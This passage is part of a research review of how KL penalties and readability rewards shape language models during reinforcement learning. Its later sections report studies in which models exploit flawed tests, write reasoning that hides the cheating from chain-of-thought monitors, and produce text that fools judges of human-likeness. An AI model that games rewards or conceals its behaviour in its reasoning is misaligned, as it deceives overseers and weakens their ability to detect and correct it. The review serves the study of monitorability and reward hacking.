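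Supervised fine-tuning needs specific labels. One version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Reinforcement learning could converge to any correct labels, and it forgot less.

When the team plotted forgetting against KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, the results from all the methods fell on one curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure.

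The team also calculated the labels that would keep the network as close as possible to its starting point while making every answer correct. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In this experiment, on-policy training therefore came near the solution closest to the starting point but didn't reach it.

The R² of 0.96 applies only to the toy problem. For the language models it was 0.71, which the team attributes to noisier estimates. KL(π₀ ‖ π) reverses the standard direction, so it hardly penalises a policy for adding text that the reference model would never write. The standard version did almost as well on the digits (R² = 0.93), but a network with ten possible labels can't write gibberish, so the experiment can't show whether either version would track gibberish.

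#### Which part of reinforcement learning matters?

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning both in training on the policy's own samples and in lowering the probability of wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry questions, using a simplified on-policy method that trains only on correct answers and an offline method, SimPO, that trains on both correct and wrong answers from fixed data. The simplified method behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning. At the same accuracy, models trained with either on-policy method had moved less from the starting model than those trained offline, so the difference came from using the policy's own samples rather than from training on wrong answers.

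#### The theorem and its assumptions

The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, training with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty ends at the fully correct policy closest to the starting point. The proof treats each round of training as two moves:

1. Keep only the correct answers among the policy's samples. Of all distributions that are always correct, the one that results is the closest to the current policy.
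2. Move the network as close as it can get to that distribution.

In the four-response example, a network that could represent any distribution would need only one round to reach Dymetman's filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to its correct answers. With β = 0, the preference for this filtered model can't come from the objective, so in the theorem it comes entirely from the path that training takes.

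The theorem requires a finite set of possible responses, and the available policies must form an exponential family, a class in which the two moves fit together. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural network policies generally don't form such a family. The theorem also requires every available policy to give every response some probability, and at least one policy to always be correct. Read literally, these last two requirements conflict whenever a wrong answer is possible, so the result can hold only as a limit that training approaches.

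Each round must also complete the second move, or come close enough that the errors add up to a finite total. Real training takes one small gradient step and then samples again, which can lead to a different solution. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, and each response has its own logit. The filtered model would give them probabilities of two thirds and one third, at a divergence of 1.2 from the starting model. Small gradient steps instead widen the gap until the first answer has nearly all the probability, at a divergence of 1.6. The starting model already wrote that answer a fifth of the time, so failing the theorem's conditions does little harm to readability in this case, even though the result isn't the closest solution.

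### Taking away the KL term

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026; first version October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty explains why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a number puzzle. They then measured the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests.

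Chen and colleagues found that GRPO with β = 0 (no KL penalty) gave about the same balance between learning and forgetting as GRPO with β = 0.05, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. They don't explain the exception. They also updated the policy immediately after sampling, so clipping had no effect. The runs with β = 0 still forgot little, even though neither a KL penalty nor clipping constrained the policy.

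Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparison with the group average, learned less but also forgot little. After training on general knowledge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 38.5 points on the other tasks with supervised fine-tuning, but gained 0.1 points with REINFORCE and 0.2 with GRPO.

For the smaller models, Chen and colleagues also report the swapped divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π). These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B, with β = 0.05 in the GRPO runs:

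| Training method | Instruction following: drop | KL | General knowledge: drop | KL | Countdown: drop | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a larger model's correct answers | 26.2 | 61.1 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 |
| Imitating its own initial correct answers | 6.9 | 52.4 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 25.3 | 796.7 |
| GRPO | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 70.6 |

(Drops are in percentage points, and a negative drop is a gain.)

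GRPO moved the model least on every task, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But the link between divergence and forgetting is weaker here. GRPO on Countdown reached a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing, while imitation on general knowledge lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39.3. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52 (R² of about 0.27).

The middle row is hard to reconcile with the idea that a nearby target is enough to keep a policy close. The starting model's own correct answers are samples from the filtered model, which is the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. Yet training on them caused severe forgetting and a large divergence, so the model evidently moved farther from the starting model than its target required.

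The likely reason is that training on stored answers keeps moving the policy towards their exact wording. With fresh samples, the average update is zero once the policy is always right. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, and most of the forgetting disappeared. The samples therefore need to be refreshed during training, but they don't have to come from the latest policy.

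The closest the paper comes to testing ordinary writing is AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's replies to everyday requests with GPT-4's. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training. It won 43.1%, 41.2% and 42.0% after GRPO on the three tasks, but only 23.5%, 11.6% and 0.0% after supervised fine-tuning on the same tasks. Training with a reward that checks only number puzzles can therefore leave a model's everyday replies about as good as before. But the paper doesn't report AlpacaEval for the runs without a KL penalty, so the penalty (β = 0.05) may explain part of this result.

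### How few weights change

Reinforcement learning also leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights hadn't changed. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged.

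In a GRPO experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the KL penalty made almost no difference to how many weights changed, with 69.8% staying the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The source of the training text mattered much more. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on text unlike the model's own left about 7% unchanged.

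Mukherjee's team had ignored any change smaller than 0.00001, so a tiny weight could double and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues counted every change in the stored number and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest reinforcement learning figures, 36% and 38%, came from versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for especially long, more than 3,000 steps in at least one case.

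Much of this stability comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits. Neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of one millionth, common optimisers move a weight by roughly a millionth per update, so the stored value changes only after about 60 updates in the same direction. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent stability disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues trained with a more precise number format and got the same performance, but nearly all the weights changed.

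Rounding is a less convincing explanation for where the changes occur. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 58%, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The runs tended to change small weights rather than those that contribute most to each layer's dominant directions. The team then rearranged the internals of two layers in another model without changing its outputs. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere, so the structure of the pretrained network was affecting which weights changed.

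Findings differ on which layers change. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread fairly evenly across the network, whereas *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of them in the middle layers, in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

None of this guarantees readable text. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of R1-Zero's weights were unchanged, yet its reasoning mixed languages. The unchanged weights are better understood as a sign of small, consistent updates than as a separate mechanism keeping the policy close.

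### Long training and many turns

The closest solution can still be far away, and small steps can add up. If an update changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the resulting divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to the weights. Twice the movement gives four times the divergence. Suppose one update produces a divergence of 0.001 and F stays roughly constant. A thousand updates in unrelated directions would produce a total of about 1, while a thousand in the same direction would produce about 1,000. On-policy sampling keeps each step near the current policy, but the current policy may already be a long way from the original.

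Published curves from runs with β = 0 show both patterns. In Lambert's OLMo 2 run, the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated without a clear trend. This would be expected if later updates no longer pushed the model in a consistent direction, although a single curve can't establish the cause. In a DAPO run by Zhu and colleagues, the divergence per token rose steadily. They emphasise that it didn't blow up, but a steady rise has no obvious stopping point. The reference drift described in *What Broke & Why* is an extreme case of such a rise.

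The long run in *Scaling Up RL* can't settle the matter, because it kept a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model.

*ARMOR* documents a different weakness: on-policy training can't recover good methods that the policy has stopped sampling. In its DAPO run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the training reward kept rising while scores on competition problems fell. The policy had narrowed onto methods that worked on the training problems but not on new ones. It wasn't exploiting a bad reward, because the same correctness rule was used for both.

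*ARMOR* stopped the decline by adding one correct answer from the run's best checkpoint to every group of samples. But using a KL penalty to pull the policy back towards the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly. So the base model may be a good anchor for wording but a poor one for a policy that has learned better ways to solve problems.

The distance between the new task and what the model already does also matters. Chen and colleagues simulated this with two bell curves, one for the model's existing knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve to its target and left the first almost untouched. When they placed the target further away, reinforcement learning began to damage the first curve.

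The text itself has broken down in tasks with many turns. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write programs for graphics chips and revise them over four turns. With no KL penalty (β = 0), the model began to produce nonsensical and repetitive output, which the developers attribute to unstable training. They tried a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but the reward stopped improving. A strict limit on the size of each gradient worked better. That limit does not depend on the starting model, so keeping the steps small was apparently enough to stabilise this run, at least for as long as it lasted.

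## Can a reward for readable text take the place of the KL penalty?

A reward for readable text can do part of what the KL penalty does, and some of it better. It can return a drifting policy to clear language, which on-policy training alone doesn't do, and it can remove garbled text that the KL penalty only keeps rare. But it covers only the text it scores and the faults it measures, and policies have learned to exploit judges of human-like writing. DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented success, was also trained with a KL penalty, so it doesn't show that the reward would have been enough by itself.

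### Counting words in the right language

DeepSeek's reward against language mixing is easy to compute:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

*DeepSeek-R1* adds a language score to the rest of the reward. A chain of thought entirely in the right language earns 1 point, the same as a correct answer, and one that is half in another language earns 0.5.

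The language reward lowers the score for mixing far more than the KL penalty did. In the earlier arithmetic, with β = 0.001, the KL penalty subtracted about 0.007 points for a switch from English into Chinese and almost nothing for the Chinese that followed. Under the language reward, a chain that is half Chinese loses 0.5 points, so that much mixing would raise the expected reward only if it made a correct answer more than 50 percentage points more likely.

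When the answers in a group are equally good, GRPO's rescaling makes the reward even stronger. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are correct, 15 are entirely in English, and the other has 2% of its words in Chinese. The mixed answer gets an advantage of −3.9, the same as a single wrong answer would get among 15 right ones.

DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from R1-style examples. The model's language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward, but its consistency held steady with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. If both runs used DeepSeek's usual β of 0.001, the KL penalty alone didn't stop the model from mixing languages.

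The reward depends only on which language each word belongs to, so English words in random order would earn the full score. A policy could also raise its reward by adding English padding instead of removing Chinese words. If 100 words out of 1,000 are Chinese, another 1,000 words of English raise the reward from 0.90 to 0.95. All of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English, so R1 may still reason in English when a user writes in another language.

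### Which part of the recipe made R1 readable?

The language reward can't fully explain the model's readable text, since DeepSeek still had to filter out mixed languages and long paragraphs after the training stage that introduced it. Training also included two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two learned rewards.

For the first round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct answers and discarded those with repetition or mixed languages. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model used their versions as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results. One effect is easy to trace. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or to avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", as the rewritten examples did. (DeepSeek wanted the reasoning to be more engaging for users, and warns that this style may earn trust that the model doesn't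 deserve.)

The second round used about 600,000 reasoning examples, filtered for correctness and readability, and about 200,000 others. DeepSeek trained the original base model on these examples, not the model that had just been through reinforcement learning. This discarded any drift in the latter model's weights and carried over only the text that passed the filters. The procedure limits drift without a KL penalty or a readability reward.

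The case for replacing the KL penalty with learned rewards is weaker. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them raised the risk that the model would exploit them. In one example, the helpfulness reward rose while the model's performance on programming contests fell.

| Part of the recipe | What it covers | Evidence that it made the reasoning readable |
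|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuning, on rewritten examples | Reasoning and answer | R1's use of "I"; no run without it |
| Language reward | Reasoning | Runs with and without it on a 7B model |
| Second fine-tuning, on filtered examples | Reasoning and answer | No run without it |
| Helpfulness reward model | Final answer only | None |
| Safety reward model | Reasoning and answer | None; its labels were "safe" and "unsafe" |

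The final stage raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1% to 87.6%. But DeepSeek gave the judge only the final answers, so the win rate doesn't measure the reasoning.

The language reward therefore accounts for the consistent language, and fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the other improvements in readability. Fine-tuning is not a reward, but it gives reinforcement learning a more readable starting point and presumably a more readable first reference model, so the KL penalty then discourages departures from clear reasoning.

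The effect of readability on performance is hard to measure. After its first stage of reinforcement learning, the more readable model scored 73.9% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, below R1-Zero's 88.1%, but its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, was 1,687, above R1-Zero's 1,444. The two models were trained differently in several respects, so neither gap can be attributed to readability alone.

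### Does a reward for the answer reach the reasoning?

DeepSeek hid the chain of thought from its helpfulness reward model to avoid interfering with the reasoning. Under GRPO, the reasoning still gets the same advantage as the answer. If a clear chain of thought and a garbled one lead to equally good answers, both are reinforced equally.

But the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes the style of one may change the other. Ryan Greenblatt suspects this happens in Anthropic's Claude models. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, he argues that these models don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the space for output, and sometimes think in the output. A reward meant for the answer would then shape the reasoning too.

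This spillover is plausible, but Greenblatt offers it as a guess. Testing it would require training the same model twice on the same problems, with a reward for the style of the answer alone added in one run, and comparing the reasoning. Checking whether a grader reads the reasoning directly is much easier. Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought and seeing whether the reward changes. That method can't detect spillover, which works through the shared weights even when the grader never sees the reasoning.

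### Is readable reasoning a sign of hidden pressure?

Researchers disagree about why some companies' models reason in ordinary English. Some think rewarding correct answers lets language drift by default, as in R1-Zero and o3, so readable reasoning suggests that something in training rewarded or taught it. Others think this reward leaves the wording largely open, and that a good starting point may be enough to keep it readable. They note that o3 is much stranger than most reasoning models, and object that the first view can't be refuted if its supporters explain every readable model by training pressure that outsiders can't see.

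Anthropic's published record seems at first to favour the second view, but later disclosures complicate this. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). A technical error later exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the reward, and also affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of Opus 4 had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

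A model can also learn its style from examples written by earlier models. *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* suggests that Anthropic put some pressure on the reasoning of models before the 4.5 series, then used examples from those models to train later ones. If so, Opus 4.5 could have learned readable reasoning from those examples, even without such pressure in its own training. A simpler explanation, also from the post, is that Claude's chains of thought are usually much shorter than o3's, so the models behave more like ordinary language models.

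Greenblatt thinks spillover and the examples that models learn from before reinforcement learning are more important causes than the accidents.

OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI reports that graders could see the reasoning of several models in some training runs, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning), but couldn't rule out effects harder to measure. The outside reviewer at Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised. Neither assessment addresses whether the grading made the reasoning easier to read.

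GPT-5.5 is more informative because its reasoning was not accidentally graded. The AI Security Institute still found that reasoning less compressed than the later GPT-6 Astra's. Accidental grading is therefore probably not necessary for fairly readable reasoning, unless GPT-5.5 inherited the style from a model whose reasoning had been graded. A developer would have to publish both where a model's early training examples came from and what its graders could see to settle the dispute.

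### A judge of human-likeness that failed

Developers can also ask a judge directly whether text seems human. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this for a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot. The reward was 1 for replies the judge classified as human-written and 0 for those it classified as machine-written.

The first judges were leading chat models prompted for the role. The reward kept rising, but the replies became strange. One rambled about "secular morality", called the reader a hero and a light, and ended by repeating the word "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human with 95% confidence. Its explanation treated the repetition and broken structure as signs of strong emotion, which means such a judge rewards the policy for writing worse.

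The team then trained two judges of their own on text from people and from language models. They tested all the judges on ordinary examples and on a hand-picked set of the replies that had fooled the prompted models:

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy on replies that had fooled prompted judges | Result as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three prompted chat models | 42% to 51% | 13% to 32% | Policy exploited prompted judges |
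| Trained judge that sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% | Policy exploited it |
| Trained judge that also sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | Usable |

The most accurate judge failed in training. The policy learned to write replies that sounded natural but didn't make sense in the conversation, and this judge couldn't detect them. The judge that worked in training had missed more than two thirds of the replies that fooled the prompted models. A fixed test contains only tricks that earlier policies have found, so a high score is weak evidence that a new policy won't find others.

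The same thing happened with the chatbot's other reward, for empathy. A conventional reward model with 72 billion parameters picked the better reply 98.0% of the time. A 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons before deciding scored 93.3% on a stricter test, which required it to pick correctly with the replies in both orders. But the conventional model favoured long replies so strongly that replies grew to the maximum length within a few training steps. Zhang and colleagues had it compare each reply with a fixed good answer, which delayed the exploitation from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000.

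Reinforcement learning also raised human-likeness only slightly on a public benchmark. The original Qwen model scored 2.85, the version fine-tuned on dialogues 3.08 and the final model 3.12. As with R1, most of the gain seems to have come from supervised examples.

These experiments compared judges and rewards, so they can't show whether a stronger KL penalty would have prevented the exploitation. The penalty prevented exploitation in Ackermann and colleagues' arithmetic runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although the judge in those runs graded answers rather than style.

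Another danger is that a policy can make its reasoning look clearer to a judge that reads the chain of thought by leaving things out. Redwood Research expects training against the chain of thought mainly to make a model less likely to write down reasoning that it doesn't need to write down. In Emmons and colleagues' terms, legibility could improve while coverage gets worse, and the judge would reward the change.

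### What each tool would do to the same four answers

The earlier four-response example brings out the differences. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus up to half a point for readability:

reward = correctness + 0.5 × readability

With an accurate judge, the readable correct answer A earns 1.5 points, the garbled correct answer B earns 1, the readable wrong answer C earns 0.5 and the exotic string D earns 0. At β = 0, the best policy always writes A. The KL penalty alone could only keep the odds of A over B at 300 to 1, so it would never eliminate B.

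Suppose the judge mistakenly gives D full marks for readability. D still earns only 0.5 points, because the correctness rule gives it no points and the readability score is capped. DeepSeek's language reward had both protections. In casual conversation there is no correct answer to check, so a mistake by the judge can decide which reply scores highest.

The protections don't cover a strange answer that is correct and also fools the judge. It would earn the same reward as A, so the two would tie at β = 0. Even a very small KL penalty would break the tie in A's favour, provided the reference model rarely writes the strange answer.

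But the KL penalty also discourages changes that readers wouldn't mind. If the reference model gives both "wait" and a stray Chinese word a probability of 1 in 1,000 at some point in an English solution, writing either one adds 6.9β to the penalty. R1-Zero came to use "wait" often as it learned to check its work. A language reward would penalize only the Chinese word, so the policy could still learn to use "wait".

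## Does staying close to the reference model mean behaving like it?

A policy can stay close to its reference model and still behave very differently, because a few unlikely words, like the "not" in the earlier example, can change what a model does. The penalty can also make cheating harder to spot, because it discourages the model from writing about the cheating.

### What a change of plan costs

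Suppose a coding model reaches a point where the next token commits it either to solving the problem or to cheating on the tests. The reference model would choose cheating with probability 0.01, and the trained policy chooses it with probability 0.99. This adds

0.99 · log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

to the divergence. As with R1-Zero's switches into Chinese, the text that follows may add almost nothing.

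Suppose another policy keeps the reference model's plan but chooses words slightly differently. At each of 1,000 places where the reference model is evenly split between two equally good words, this policy picks one of them 60% of the time. Each shift adds 0.02 nats to the KL divergence, for a total of 20. With β = 0.02, the penalty for this harmless change of style is 0.4 points, compared with 0.09 for the decision to cheat.

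In real models, too, a small share of tokens can decide the result. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reinforcement-trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen models with their base model. The next-token probabilities had barely changed at more than 83% of positions after DAPO, which has no KL term, and at over 98% after SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe.

They then had the base model answer AIME 2024 problems, but used the SimpleRL model's choice of token where the two models disagreed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens raised accuracy from about 8% to about 25%, matching the SimpleRL model. Replacing about 5% of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its accuracy to 8%. Most of the base model's substitutes were plausible in context, so a reader might not have noticed the choices that mattered. The experiment tested mathematical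 skill rather than honesty, but a decision to cheat could depend on just as few tokens.

### Sentences or strategies?

The online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* contains two opposing views of what the penalty restrains. The opening post observes that language models seldom pursue a goal by bizarre means, whereas the game-playing systems of the 2010s often did. It suggests that this may be because modern training limits changes in the probabilities of actions, which would make a model unlikely to try an extreme strategy unless something similar had already worked. A reply argues that the penalty mostly works from sentence to sentence, so it prevents gibberish but still allows a model to write beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating.

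Which view is right depends on the size of the divergence. All possible responses can be divided into those that follow some extreme plan and those that don't. The divergence over these two groups can't be larger than the divergence over whole responses, so the total divergence limits how often the policy can follow the plan. If the reference model would follow it once in a trillion responses, a policy with a total divergence of 1 nat can follow it at most 4% of the time. The limit rises to 39% at 10 nats and 74% at 20 nats, the divergence produced by the harmless change of style. A small divergence therefore restrains extreme strategies, but one large enough to allow ordinary changes in wording may not.

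Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested such limits in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* by giving a policy a fixed divergence budget for a whole conversation. The policy wrote a teacher's lines, the base model Mixtral wrote a student's, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies sounded. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to leave its lines empty. The student's replies then tended to be empty too, which earned a neutral score. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty lines, because the base model then predicted more empty lines as well. A language model acting as judge preferred the base model's own conversations 88.7% of the time.

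When the team lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, the divergence per token fell, but empty replies were at least as frequent as before. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, because behaviour in a long task can change completely even when the divergence per token is low.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a general result about an idealised reference model, which imitates people by weighing every computable explanation of their behaviour and favours those with short programs. Any program that fits people's past behaviour has a slightly longer counterpart that acts identically until a new kind of event occurs, then pursues reward. Both fit the past data equally well. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the longer program keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ times the weight of the shorter one. A policy that switches to pursuing reward after the event then has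 a divergence of at most about 21 nats, however much human behaviour the imitator has learned from. Real language models are not ideal imitators, and the experiment didn't test whether the most rewarding strategies have short programs, but it did show a policy switching once to a simple strategy that people would rarely follow.

A policy with a low average divergence can also produce rare, extreme responses. Following the one-in-a-trillion plan once in every 1,000 responses adds only about 0.02 nats to the average. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), if a reward model's errors include enough enormous overestimates, a policy with low divergence can get an extreme average reward without any improvement in real quality. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, prevents this particular failure.

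For tasks with many steps, it may work better to limit changes in the situations a policy reaches than in its actions. In a simulation of blood glucose control, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that policies with similar action probabilities produced very different glucose levels. Across the five environments tested, penalising changes in the situations reached worked better than penalising changes in the actions. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a weight on this kind of penalty that would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a cheating one, but in many of its simple grid worlds, no such weight existed.

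### Does the penalty prevent cheating?

The penalty works best against cheating that also looks strange, such as the extra brackets and HTML tags that Ackermann and colleagues saw. It is much less effective against cheating in ordinary words or code.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows that the penalty can preserve cheating. The authors trained a tiny network to multiply single digits, using a checker that accepted certain wrong answers. At the start, those answers made up about 13% of the responses that earned a reward. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one question, training without a penalty cut their share to 2.5%, because the same answers failed on all the other questions. With a penalty of β = 0.3, their share stayed at about 13%, and accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 97.8% without the penalty.

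This follows from the odds formula, because the accepted wrong answers earned the same reward as the right ones. The penalty should help when ordinary training would make cheating more common. That happened in some of Li and colleagues' runs where one wrong answer passed on every question. The network had only about 100,000 parameters and gave two-digit answers, so the size of these effects may not carry over to language models.

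Supervised fine-tuning offers more direct evidence that a KL term can restrain behaviour. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) studies cases where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. It cites work in which a KL term suppressed the wider misbehaviour, although a little training without the term brought it back. In the paper's own experiments, the term also made some harmless tasks much harder to learn.

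The best result comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, which applies the KL term only to the model's predictions for the prompt tokens. On three tasks where standard training produced cheating rates of up to 100%, this kept the rate below 3%, with equal or better accuracy. The KL term did not constrain the response, so the model's representation of the task seems to have been what mattered.

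### Cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that a KL penalty can remove signs of cheating from a model's chain of thought without stopping the cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) first reported the effect, in open models trained on programming problems with flawed tests. The prompt described the flaws and instructed the models not to exploit them and to keep their reasoning faithful to their output. Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters learned to exploit the flaws anyway, with and without a penalty. With the penalty at β = 0.02, their reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem while the submitted code cheated.

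That comparison used single runs. In June 2026, UK AISI published *Preliminary investigation*, a follow-up by the same researchers that repeated it with three random seeds for Olmo-3-32B and changed only the penalty. The models learned to cheat in both conditions, and a language-model monitor found their reasoning consistently less faithful with the penalty. The team also tried one seed of Qwen-2.5-32B and two changes to the Olmo training:

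| Model | KL penalty | Reasoning that matched what the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | None | Nearly all |
| Olmo-3-32B | Reasoning and code | Consistently less |
| Olmo-3-32B | Code only | About half |
| Olmo-3-32B | Reasoning and code, plus a penalty for unfaithful reasoning | Nearly all |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | None | About 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Reasoning and code | Almost none |

It isn't surprising that the penalty failed to stop the cheating. The team had kept only problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time, so honest work rarely earned the 4-point reward for passing the tests. If one ignores how the algorithm rescales rewards, 4 points would offset the penalty for a divergence of 200 nats at β = 0.02. In the March experiments, though, the 32-billion-parameter model learned to cheat faster when β was lower, so the penalty did restrain cheating somewhat.

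### Why the penalty affects the reasoning

UK AISI favours the explanation that the penalty suppresses the words that describe the cheating. The reference model would rarely write a plan to exploit the tests, so writing one adds to the divergence. If the policy can cheat without writing the plan down, the plan earns no extra reward, and training can reduce the penalty by removing the plan. The policy still writes cheating code because that code earns the reward.

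The KL penalty therefore acts like a small, unintended reward for reasoning that resembles an honest attempt. It can keep the text close to the reference model's while leaving behaviour unconstrained, which makes the text a worse guide to behaviour. The problem is easy to miss because the reasoning may be perfectly legible.

Several results support this explanation. The reasoning diverged much less from the reference model in the unfaithful runs than in runs that rewarded faithfulness. Olmo learned the same exploits without a KL penalty but described them, so memorising a few simple exploits can't by itself explain why a model's reasoning leaves them out. A strong penalty doesn't seem necessary for the effect, since the KL term made up only about 2% to 3% of the total loss.

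But this explanation is incomplete, because about half of the reasoning was still unfaithful when the penalty applied only to the code. Training on the code may have changed the reasoning through the shared weights, or the model may have kept its habit of writing about honest solutions. Qwen's high rate of unfaithful reasoning without any penalty suggests that such habits matter.

The penalty for unfaithful reasoning worked better and was only 0.5 points, compared with 4 points for passing the tests. However, the penalty used the same language-model judge that measured the result, and the team worries that optimising for such a judge could have side effects.

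On separate tests, the models that described their cheating also showed misaligned behaviour about three times as often as the models that hid it. The team suggests that a model that reasons openly about cheating may absorb the bad behaviour more deeply, whereas a silent model may only memorise the exploits. If so, the KL penalty did restrain behaviour outside the coding task. But Golechha and colleagues warned in March that misalignment is harder to detect in models with unfaithful reasoning, so part of the difference could come from the tests missing it in those models.

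### Removing the penalty isn't enough

Models can also hide cheating when training has no KL penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models without a KL term, using rewards that contradicted the instructions. On one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models wrote up to three times the permitted length while discussing in their reasoning how to stay within the limit. Across three tasks, a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses that cheated.

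The prompts may explain the difference from Olmo. UK AISI's prompts described the flaws in the tests, so a model had a reason to mention them, while Yan and Hewitt's prompts gave only the official task. Yan and Hewitt also had a language model infer what the reward actually favoured from earlier responses and their scores. When they added this description to the prompts, the models began to mention it in their reasoning, and two measures of how well a monitor could detect the problem rose by 24 and 42 percentage points.

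It is unclear how often any of this happens in the training of commercial models. UK AISI used only three exploits, all simple, and the same ones worked on every problem. A model that has to work out an exploit step by step is more likely to reveal it in its reasoning, because removing the plan would lower its reward. But the team also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini could almost always find known exploits in several test environments without writing any reasoning.

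Outsiders also don't know which companies use a KL penalty on the chain of thought. UK AISI argues that companies that say they don't optimise their models' reasoning should disclose any such penalty, along with other training methods that indirectly reward some kinds of reasoning over others.
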